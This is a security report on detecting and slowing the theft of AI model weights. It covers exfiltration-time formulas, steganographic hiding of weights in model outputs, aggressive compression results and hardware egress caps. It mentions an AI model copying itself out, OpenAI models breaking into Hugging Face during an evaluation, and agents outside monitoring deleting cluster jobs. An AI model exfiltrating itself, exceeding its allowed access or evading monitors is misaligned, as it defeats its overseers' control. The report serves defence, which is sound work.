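# Detecting and containing the theft of AI model weights while it is under way

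## What is stolen, and why prevention alone is not relied on

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Training is a long computation that adjusts billions of these numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and the finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models' answers. Someone who copies the weight files can run the model itself without the company's knowledge or consent. Security engineers use "exfiltration" to mean the unauthorised copying of data out of its owner's systems.

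Most security work aims to keep intruders away from the files. In detection and containment, the defender assumes an intruder has already got through and tries to slow the copying, notice it, stop it, and make any data already taken less useful.

### The files and their copies

Weights are stored on disk as ordinary but very large files. The running example in this report is a model with 500 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weights fill 1 terabyte (TB).

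*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else a developer owns. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but an engineer can memorise it, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights.

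A developer holds many copies of a model's weights. There is one on the training cluster, the linked machines that produce the model, and there are others in backups and with researchers who study or adjust the model. Inference servers, which run the model to answer users, also need the full set of weights, and they are harder to protect because a commercial service has to be online. Some customers run the model on their own premises. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights, said that copies were sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to end the practice. Cloud companies own many of the machines that hold weights, and critics dispute how far a developer can vouch for those machines.

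The copies also differ. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internal models, lists versions that developers never release, including "helpful-only" models without the usual safeguards and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief who steals one of these has less work to do than one who steals the public version.

Stealing model weights means copying them, so the original stays in place. The thief can make any number of further copies, and no one can recall them. The developer's account bans and usage monitoring work only on its own servers. The stolen weights include the model's safety training, but as Thiergart pointed out, whoever holds the weights can train it away. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists feared uses that include a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model without safeguards and a state using one for surveillance and war.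 Theft is not a concern for models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as most of the leading Chinese laboratories have done.

### Leaks on the public record

Few losses of model weights are publicly known. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. In early 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. RAND counted LLaMA as a certain case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It cited a model from the French company Mistral, which surfaced in January 2024, as an arguable second case. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

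In the LLaMA and Mistral cases, people with permission to hold the files passed them on, and no alarm on the developers' own networks would have caught that.

No developer has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights (those of the most capable models of the day) in 2025 or 2026. The closest incident was a theft of access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a security blogger's reading of the company's document, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For roughly two weeks, the key let them query Mythos Preview, a powerful model then on restricted release, but they did not get the weights.

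The absence of publicly reported thefts is only weak evidence that model weights are safe. According to RAND, most intrusions by well-organised groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Distillation is a different problem

Much of the 2026 news about "stolen" AI models concerned distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Distillers never obtain the weights; they open accounts, often under false names, ask many questions and keep the replies. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare reported. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of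 such campaigns, and its technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that they let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September a joint advisory from three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and put the total taken at billions of tokens since 2024, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported.

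Weight theft and distillation leave different traces. Text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a distiller who collects a billion tokens receives about 4 gigabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the 1 TB in the standing example. If the inference servers in that example send users 1 TB of legitimate text a day, the distiller's share would be hard to notice among a few hours of ordinary traffic, and a limit on outgoing data that would stop weight theft would not affect distillation. Developers fight distillation by checking who opens an account and by hiding or paraphrasing the model's intermediate reasoning, but these measures do not stop an intruder in the data centre from stealing the weights.

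RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of attacks because it set out to cover mimicry of a model as well as theft. According to the blogger's account of Anthropic's August report, the company expects stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

### How a theft proceeds

An outside thief must get in, reach the weights, prepare them, and move them out. RAND catalogued 38 ways to advance such a theft, in nine categories, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority.

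Attackers can get in through a software flaw, including a zero-day, which is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. They can also get in by tricking an employee, paying a bribe, compromising a supplier's equipment, or using a $180 USB cable that gives them remote control of a computer. An insider does not need to break in, and neither would an AI model that tried to copy itself out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force, treats that possibility as a distinct form of insider threat.

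The first machine an intruder controls rarely holds the weights. The intruder has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and gaining permissions, until they reach one that holds the weights or find a forgotten copy with poorer protection. Each step requires logging in somewhere or opening something, which gives the defender a chance to notice.

Preparing the weights before moving them is optional but useful to the thief. Large models are usually stored in many files across several machines, so the thief may need to gather and decrypt them. The thief can also compress the weights so there is less to move, and split or disguise the result to attract less attention.

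The thief then has to get the data out, and can send it over a network connection, hidden in what looks like normal traffic, or carry it out on a disk. The developer has lost no weights until this last stage, however deep the intruder has got. Even then the loss grows gradually, and a defender who interrupts the transfer leaves the thief with a partial copy.

### RAND's scale and where developers stand

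RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that people in this field now use to rate a developer's defences. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and asked how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods. It used their answers to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and comes with a list of the measures RAND estimated to be the minimum needed.

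| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
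| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states at full effort |

The gap between the last two rows is wide. SL4 concerns operations that the leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine the equivalent of a thousand people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones, so the judgements behind the upper levels are less reliable than those behind the lower ones.

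No developer publicly rates itself on this scale. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft standard, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few perhaps had some SL4 measures, and that some were much lower. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at broadly SL3. Its evidence of progress beyond that was modest. Anthropic had adopted one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run. It also limited outgoing data, but enforced those limits in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

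When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers. Its August 2026 risk report kept roughly that scope. By the blogger's account, the report covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and leaves out sophisticated insiders and states that can chain together new zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against the insiders and states it leaves out. Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems, but its claim agrees with the outside estimates.

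Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap as updated on 19 October 2026. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, though without equally strong physical protection, and planned to put some inference systems into isolated environments soon. The SL5 task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5, the top security level, by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force thinks SL5 will matter most when AI systems can automate AI research, but expects that it will probably not arrive before then.

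### The case for detection

The argument for working on detection as well as prevention runs through four premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

Some intrusions will succeed, and this is the safest of the four premises. By the estimates above, the best-defended developers do not expect to keep out a determined state, and even SL5 means only that a system could plausibly thwart one. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending. Attackers are also getting faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

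Weights are large, which RAND thought made their theft easier to monitor or prevent. It assumed that frontier models would take up terabytes and keep growing. A developer's research secrets can be worth as much as its weights, but some fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Monitoring the volume of outgoing data would hardly help with a loss like that, though it might help when someone is stealing a terabyte of weights.

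How long it takes to move that much data depends on the connection it leaves through. An unrestricted, fast data-centre link can carry a terabyte in minutes, but the developer can slow the transfer by enforcing a limit on how much data may leave (an egress cap). RAND asks for such a limit in hardware from SL4 upwards. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical restriction on bandwidth around the machines that hold the weights, one that works even if every other measure has failed.

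Finally, the defender has to be able to use the time. A person or an automated system must notice the transfer, judge that it is not innocent, and be able to stop it. An incident in July 2026 suggests that this is possible. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and zero-days to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents had detected and stopped the activity, and had begun to reconstruct it, before OpenAI's staff got in touch. This was not a theft of secret weights, and the intruders did get in, but the defenders stopped them while the intrusion was still under way.

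In the contractors' break-in at Anthropic, the company shut off the stolen access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had by then lasted about two weeks. If the contractors had been copying files, they would have had almost all of that time before the response began, so a faster response would have helped very little. Staff also found out late in another episode from the August report, in which AI agents outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. No monitor had flagged the agents, and staff learned of the deletions from the damage.

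The main objection to this approach is that detection is useless if the theft finishes before anyone reacts. The developer learns that the model has been stolen but can do nothing to get it back. Automated attackers make this problem worse because they work so quickly. The Hugging Face intruders carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, KQED reported, and at that pace an attack may be over before a human analyst reads the alert.

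The objection is correct for a developer whose weights sit behind a fast, unrestricted connection, so detection has to be combined with measures that slow the thief down. Exfiltration time is how long the thief needs to move out a usable copy, and containment time runs from the first stolen byte until the outflow stops. Detection saves the model only if containment time is shorter than exfiltration time, so a cap on outbound data that stretches a transfer from minutes to weeks can help the defender more than a better alarm. A patient thief may accept the delay and send so little each day that the traffic looks normal, which gives the defender more days to catch him but less evidence on each day. Limits on network traffic don't slow a thief who carries a disk out of the building, so guards and searches are still necessary.

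## Working out how long a theft would take

Exfiltration time is roughly the size of the stolen file divided by the speed at which it leaves. The 1 TB of weights in the standing example is 8 trillion bits, at eight bits to the byte. A data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second can carry that in 80 seconds, and a link of 1 gigabit per second needs a little over two hours. If the thief can send no more than the servers normally send to users, which is 1 TB a day, the copy takes a day. That averages about 93 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of what the faster link could carry.

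If the defender caps the outflow at that level, copying the weights takes at least one day. To finish that fast, the thief would have to use all of the allowed outflow, so every user's request would fail and someone would probably notice before the day was over. A thief who wants to stay hidden would use only part of it, and the copy would take proportionally longer, so using a tenth of the outflow would take ten days.

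### How big the weights are, and how much text goes out

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) offered the example's two figures as rough guesses in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* and asked readers for better ones. They started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and that handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. They counted two bytes per token, treated half the tokens as output, assumed that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, and arrived at 1 TB of output a day. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each fill 2 TB, not the 500 GB they wrote down, so their assumptions lead to 4 TB. A reader who replied to the essay put output at only about a tenth of all tokens. With that share and four bytes per token, the estimate is 1.6 TB, so 1 TB is still usable as a round number.

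The same reader suggested that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day and that a frontier model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB, and the essay's author largely agreed.

Token counts have grown a lot since then. Google's models processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, up from 480 trillion a year earlier, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web (*Google pokazał swoją potęgę*, 2026). If a tenth of those tokens are output, at four bytes each, Google sends out roughly 43 TB of text a day across all its models and sites. The part that developers buy through Google's programming interfaces grew from 19 billion tokens a minute in May to about 22 billion as of Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, reports that it had reached nearly 32 billion by October and thinks that much of the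 traffic comes from Google's own search and office products.

Totals like these overstate what leaves a data centre, because they include the text users send in and the reasoning models do before they answer. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the world's total token count grew 39-fold but output tokens only 30-fold, according to a consultancy's figures in Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026). Anyone estimating output from a total therefore has to subtract a growing share of it. The total also has to be split between models and sites, and companies do not publish that split.

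The firmest numbers for the size of the weights come from published models. *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up 1.56 TB on the hosting site Hugging Face (Willison, 2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot adapted the model to four-bit weights in the later stages of training, so running it doesn't require a 16-bit version, which would take up 5.6 TB.

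Closed developers say much less about the size of their models. Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" without giving an exact size. Elon Musk has put his company's Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters and Grok-5 at 6 trillion.

Outsiders have tried to infer the rest. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, quizzed models on 1,400 facts, many of them obscure, on the principle that a model needs a certain number of parameters to store a given number of facts. He fitted a line to the scores of open models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models, which put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran his code. They found that it rounded small models' negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 of the questions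 were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they corrected both faults, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They don't believe that number either, and take the sixfold drop as a sign that the method is fragile. Li's paper now gives ranges instead of single figures. On these estimates, the weights of GPT-5.5 could take up anything from 0.75 TB (1.5 trillion parameters at four bits each) to 19 TB (9.7 trillion at sixteen bits each).

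The exfiltration time depends on the ratio of the model's size to the amount of data the servers send each day. A 5 TB model on servers that send 5 TB a day gives the same worst case of one day, so growth in both models and traffic does not by itself make the example out of date.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the ratio to stay within bounds, which Ryan Greenblatt set out in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). A developer that wants the most capable model for its money trains on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt argued that a company's best model would generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it was trained on, since a company that expected heavier use should instead spend more on training a better model. He concluded that a top model's lifetime output would probably exceed the size of its weights by no more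 than a few orders of magnitude. The reference model is consistent with this estimate, since at 1 TB a day it sends out 365 times its own size in a year. Cheap models built for mass use, however, produce far more text relative to their size.

The ratio can be much worse for the defender when the secret is small. Some organisations run a public model with a private LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a 100 MB adapter on a server that sends out 1 GB a day. A thief who could use all of that outflow would have the adapter in 2.4 hours.

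### A formula for a hidden theft

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a theft would take if the thief did not want to disturb the service at all. The thief already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but cannot carry out a disk. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only data in the expected formats, so the thief has to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. To collect them, the thief opens many user accounts and asks ordinary-looking questions. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one.

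The time in days is then

*T = (M / C) / (E × N × s)*

where *M* is the size of the weights in bits, *C* the compression factor, *E* the number of bits an average user receives in a day, *N* the number of accounts the thief uses each day, and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If *p* is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any one day, the thief finishes undetected with probability *(1 − p)* raised to the power *T*.

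The worked case uses a model of roughly GPT-4's reputed size, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits (3.6 TB). It assumes 100 million daily users who read an average of ten pages of text a day each, which is 240,000 bits at 500 words a page and six characters a word. The share of users a thief could control before the pattern became obvious is a guess of 0.2 per cent, or 200,000 accounts. Earlier research on steganography, the hiding of data in innocent-looking content, had managed up to five bits per word, and a word occupies about 40 bits, so the hidden share of the text is set at 0.1. The daily chance of detection is 0.001.

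The thief collects 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits, or 600 MB, a day. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days (more than 16 years), and the chance of finishing undetected is about 0.2 per cent. If the thief first compresses the weights by a factor of 32, the theft takes 188 days and the chance rises to 83 per cent.

Images change the result more than compression does. Brown and colleagues estimate that a compressed image is 1.5 MB, as much data as 50 days of an average user's text. The table applies their formula to each kind of service they considered, holding constant the number of accounts, the hidden share and the daily chance of detection.

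| What an average user receives each day | Thief collects per day | Time, uncompressed | Time at 32× | Chance of success, uncompressed and at 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% and 83% |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% and 99.6% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 99.4% and 99.98% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | both above 99.9% |

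Google said in May 2026 that users had already made more than 50 billion images with its Nano Banana model, according to Spider's Web. At 1.5 MB each, those images would take up 75,000 TB, nearly five years' worth of the text output estimated above. A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping the language model's weights off the machines that produce and send the images. Brown and colleagues recommend this separation because the servers holding the weights then need only enough bandwidth for text.

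Their text-only thief takes 6,000 days and the worst case in the standing example takes one, mainly because the text-only thief uses a much smaller share of the outflow. A hundred million users reading ten pages each receive 3 TB a day, and the thief's 600 MB is one part in 5,000 of that. The same share of the reference case's 1 TB daily outflow is 200 MB, so stealing the 1 TB model would still take 5,000 days, which shows that model size explains little of the difference. Any estimate of exfiltration time therefore depends heavily on how much of the outflow a thief can use before someone notices.

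Greenblatt thought the usable share would be small. Faking a great deal of traffic for months is hard even for someone deep inside the data centre, and a thief who tampers with real users' answers makes them worse, which the users may notice. But ten pages a day is a low figure now that programmers leave AI agents running for hours. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that about 20 people working on AI safety received 5 GB in a week from programming interfaces and agents. That is roughly 36 MB each per day, 1,200 times as much as the average user in the formula. A thief who had a thousand such accounts and used a tenth of each answer for hidden data would collect 3.6 GB a day, six times as much as from 200,000 ordinary accounts, and would have the uncompressed reference model in 280 days.

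### How small a usable copy can be

The compression factor depends on how much damage to the model the thief will accept. Developers routinely compress models by rounding each weight to fewer bits, and they can reach about four bits with little loss. They stop there because the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief doesn't need to run the compressed model, so they can compress it further, spend days unpacking it after the theft, and repair some of the damage with further training.

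Brown and colleagues tested how far weights can be compressed. They cut each layer's weights into short groups and replaced each group with the number of the nearest entry in a small list of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times, and added a scaling factor for each group. After unpacking the weights, they briefly trained the damaged model on ordinary text and instructions. They compared this method with AQLM, a leading method for models that must run in compressed form. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25.

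| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Brown and colleagues' method | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5) | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5) | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only 1.6 points, whereas AQLM had reduced its score to the level of guessing. Brown and colleagues call this 16× compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The repair used 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the original training. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6, so the repair did not simply teach the model from scratch.

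The larger model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, below that of the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a thief would have done better to steal the smaller model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, and more training might have recovered more. But the experiment does not show that it would, and at three bits their method had no advantage over AQLM.

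Brown and colleagues base their case for much stronger compression on a different measurement, the average squared difference between the original weights and the restored ones. For Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, this error stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be 160× compression. In the Pythia family, larger models had smaller errors at the same compression. If larger models also kept more of their abilities, frontier models would be the easiest to compress. But small errors in every layer can add up as a model runs, and Brown and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the full tests on the Llama models. Their work therefore doesn't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model can still answer questions at 0.1 bits per parameter. An earlier version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika, 2024), claimed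 "up to 16×". The 2026 paper's abstract claims 16× to 100×, but the test scores support only the bottom of that range.

The time estimate assumes 32× compression, or half a bit per parameter. The closest setting tested was 0.58 bits, at which Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points. The 188-day theft would therefore yield a noticeably worse model if a frontier model compresses as well as Qwen2-1.5B, and perhaps a much worse one if it behaves like Qwen2-7B.

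Compressing a model to two bits per weight or lower remains much harder than compressing it to three or four, according to *BiSCo-LLM*, a paper from July 2026. In August a developer published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a 2.5-bit version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that takes up about 0.9 TB. These projects aim to produce models that run efficiently, so they don't test how far a thief could compress a model if they were willing to spend time and money repairing it afterwards.

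The Kimi example also shows that measuring compression from a nominal 16 bits per parameter exaggerates the time a thief would save. Going from 16 bits to 2.5 is a compression factor of 6.4, but a thief in Moonshot's data centre would find the 1.56 TB version, and compressing that to 0.9 TB would save less than half the time. Similarly, if the developer in the standing example served its 500 billion parameters at four bits each, the file would already be 250 GB. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter, or 72 GB, would make the theft about 3.5 times faster, rather than the 14 times calculated from 16 bits.

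The table below shows how long it would take to steal the reference model at these sizes. The first column is the share of the 1 TB daily outflow that the thief can use for stolen data.

| Share of outflow | 1 TB (16 bits) | 250 GB (4 bits) | 72 GB (1.15 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 day | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| One tenth | 10 days | 2.5 days | 17 hours |
| 0.5 per cent | 200 days | 50 days | 14 days |
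| 0.02 per cent | 5,000 days | 1,250 days | 360 days |

The right-hand column assumes that a frontier model stands compression as well as Qwen2-1.5B did. A cautious defender would plan for it anyway.

### The trouble with a fixed chance of detection

The success rates are less reliable than the times. Brown and colleagues assumed the daily detection chance of 0.001 rather than measuring it, reasoning that a thief would adjust his activity to keep it low. They then held it constant whatever the thief did. In the table of services above, the amount stolen per day rises from 0.6 GB to 23 TB, nearly 40,000-fold, but the defender is no more likely to notice on any given day.

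If the chance of detection is the same each day, a faster theft is more likely to succeed. Doubling the thief's accounts in the text-only case shortens the compressed theft from 188 days to 94 and raises his chance of success from 83 to 91 per cent. If the daily chance of detection instead rose in proportion to the rate of theft, doubling the speed would double the daily risk but halve the number of days, and his chance of success would stay at 83 per cent. Brown and colleagues list their assumption of a fixed daily chance as a limitation. They also leave out the computing the thief must do on the victim's servers to compress the weights. A defender might spot this, though they suggest the thief could avoid notice by working through the weights in small pieces.

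The formula also assumes that a monitor's chance of catching the theft on one day is independent of whether it missed it the day before. In practice, a monitor that can't recognise a particular trick will probably go on missing it. Suppose there is an even chance that the defender's tools cannot detect the thief's method, and that otherwise they catch it with a probability of 0.002 a day. The average daily probability is still 0.001, but the thief's chance of completing the 6,000-day theft is now about 50 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, because in half of the cases the tools would never detect it. Very long exfiltration times protect the weights only if the defender keeps changing and testing the detectors.

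The formula is more useful for working out how good detection must be. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the 188-day theft before it finishes, the defender needs about a 1.2 per cent chance of detecting it each day. For the 3.7-day theft from a service with images, the defender needs a 47 per cent chance each day. Even that is too low in practice, because Brown and colleagues count a theft as failed from the moment of detection, while a real team still has to stop the outflow. A response that takes a day or two would take up much of a 3.7-day theft but almost none of a 188-day one.

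### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) classifies thefts by whether people have time to react and whether the stolen weights are still worth having when the theft is complete.

A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene. In their example, an attacker has compromised 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the reference model that is 100 MB per server, which takes less than a second at 1 gigabit per second. At that speed, the only thing that helps is a limit on outgoing data that is already in force, such as the one in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. A limit on the whole data centre matters more here than a limit on each machine, because each server sends only a small share of the total.

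An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives staff time to act on an alarm, so spending on monitoring and a practised response is most useful in this range. In the standing example, a cap at the level of normal traffic slows a theft only to the edge of this range. If the thief pushes out all the legitimate traffic, he needs a day to take the full file and under two hours to take a heavily compressed one.

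Slowing a theft so that it takes months or years helps partly because the developer has more time to detect it and partly because the model ages. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives two years as a period after which the stolen model would be meaningfully behind newer ones. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so even one year may be enough to make a stolen model much less valuable to a commercial rival. Ageing offers less protection when the thief wants the model for an attack, because a model that could help someone build a weapon when the theft began can still do so when it ends.

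Rinberg and colleagues aim to push thieves from the intermediate range into the slow one. They re-run a sample of the model's answers on a trusted machine to check that the model produced them, which leaves a thief who wants to avoid detection very little room to hide data. In their tests on one open model, less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information could carry stolen weights. They calculate that stealing the full file of a 1 TB model with 1 TB of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief could first shrink the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, as Brown and colleagues did with their smallest model, the theft would take about two weeks even with the check, and the defender would again need people ready to respond.

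## Limiting how much data can leave

An egress cap can hold even when the thief controls the servers, provided that a separate device enforces the cap and the servers cannot change it. An intruder with administrator rights can switch off monitoring software on those servers or falsify its records, but still cannot send out more data than the cap allows. If only 100 GB a day can leave, a thief needs at least ten days to take the 1 TB reference model, however many passwords they have stolen or servers they control.

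The device can be simple, because it only has to count bytes and stop forwarding them at the limit. Roy Rinberg, replying to readers of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimated that this would take under 200 lines of code, or just a wire with too little bandwidth to exceed the limit. Engineers can check a program that short line by line, which would be impractical for all the software on thousands of inference servers.

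The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a hardware limit on outgoing data so low that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long even if nobody noticed the attempt. According to the draft, this works only where the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and developers need other controls where it isn't. The reference case doesn't meet that condition, because the servers send out as much text data each day as the size of the model. A cap there would delay theft by about a day, and the developer could extend the delay only by reducing the legitimate output that has to leave.

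### Where to put the cap

A developer can cap each server, the data centre's only outgoing line, or both. Suppose 10,000 servers share the reference traffic, each sending an average of 100 MB a day. Work shifts between servers from hour to hour, so the cap on each must be well above that average, say 200 MB a day. A thief who controls a single server needs 5,000 days to take the full file, but a thief who controls all of them can take 2 TB a day and finish in 12 hours. A cap on the shared line can be much closer to 1 TB a day, because busy and idle servers balance out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also expects upload limits to apply to whole data centres rather than to small groups of chips.

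The same arithmetic applies to a developer with several sites. If ten data centres each carry a tenth of the traffic under a cap of 100 GB a day, a thief inside one of them needs ten days to take what a thief inside all ten could take in one day.

The cap applies only to data sent through the outgoing line, so data must have no other way out of the building. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for Redwood Research describes a data centre with thick concrete walls, a metal shield against radio signals, and a single entrance for people, power and data cables. Guards would search and scan everyone who leaves. Splitters in the outgoing optical fibre would feed several independent counters, some with chips from unusual manufacturing processes in case ordinary chips contain a back door. The counters would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read. He also wanted a cable physically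 unable to carry the weights out quickly, in case every counter failed, and some allowance for data hidden in the timing of messages, which a byte counter would not measure.

Thiergart and colleagues draw the boundary more tightly, around a "weight enclave" inside a single building. The enclave contains only the machines that need direct access to the weights and only the software those machines need. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. That would make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large updates frequently. Thiergart and colleagues concede in the draft that such training may be infeasible, and offer a daily exchange of disks as a speculative alternative. A thief could also use the disks to take the weights out, so the developer would have to control them as strictly as the line.

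### Room for busy hours

One reader of the text-compression essay objected that a cap must be higher than average traffic to allow for peaks. Suppose the reference servers send text at 1.5 times their average rate for eight hours a day and at 0.75 times that rate for the other sixteen. A line with just enough capacity for the busy hours can carry 1.5 TB a day, so a thief who took it over could get the full file in 16 hours instead of 24.

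Rinberg's answer was a standard networking method called a token bucket (unrelated to a language model's tokens). The device keeps an allowance that refills at a steady rate, and every byte sent uses some of it. Unused allowance builds up in quiet hours for use in busy ones. With a refill of 1.1 TB a day and up to 150 GB of unused allowance stored, the servers in this example have enough allowance for their busy period. No more than 1.25 TB can leave in any 24 hours, and over a month the limit averages close to 1.1 TB a day.

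A thief on a fast line could use a stored allowance of 150 GB to send out the smallest usable copy, estimated in the previous section at 72 GB, within seconds. The developer therefore needs to limit the line's speed as well as the total amount of data sent. If the line carries at most 1.5 times the average rate, sending the same copy takes a little over an hour. Keeping the stored allowance smaller than any copy worth stealing would be safer still, and this is easier if the developer compresses its traffic.

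The same reader pointed out that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. But a thief causes failures only by taking capacity that users need. If the cap is 1.1 TB a day and users need 1 TB, a thief can send the 100 GB of slack each day without making any requests fail. At that rate the full file takes ten days and the 72 GB copy about 17 hours. Generous slack therefore hurts the defender in two ways, by raising the cap and by letting the thief send data under it without causing an outage.

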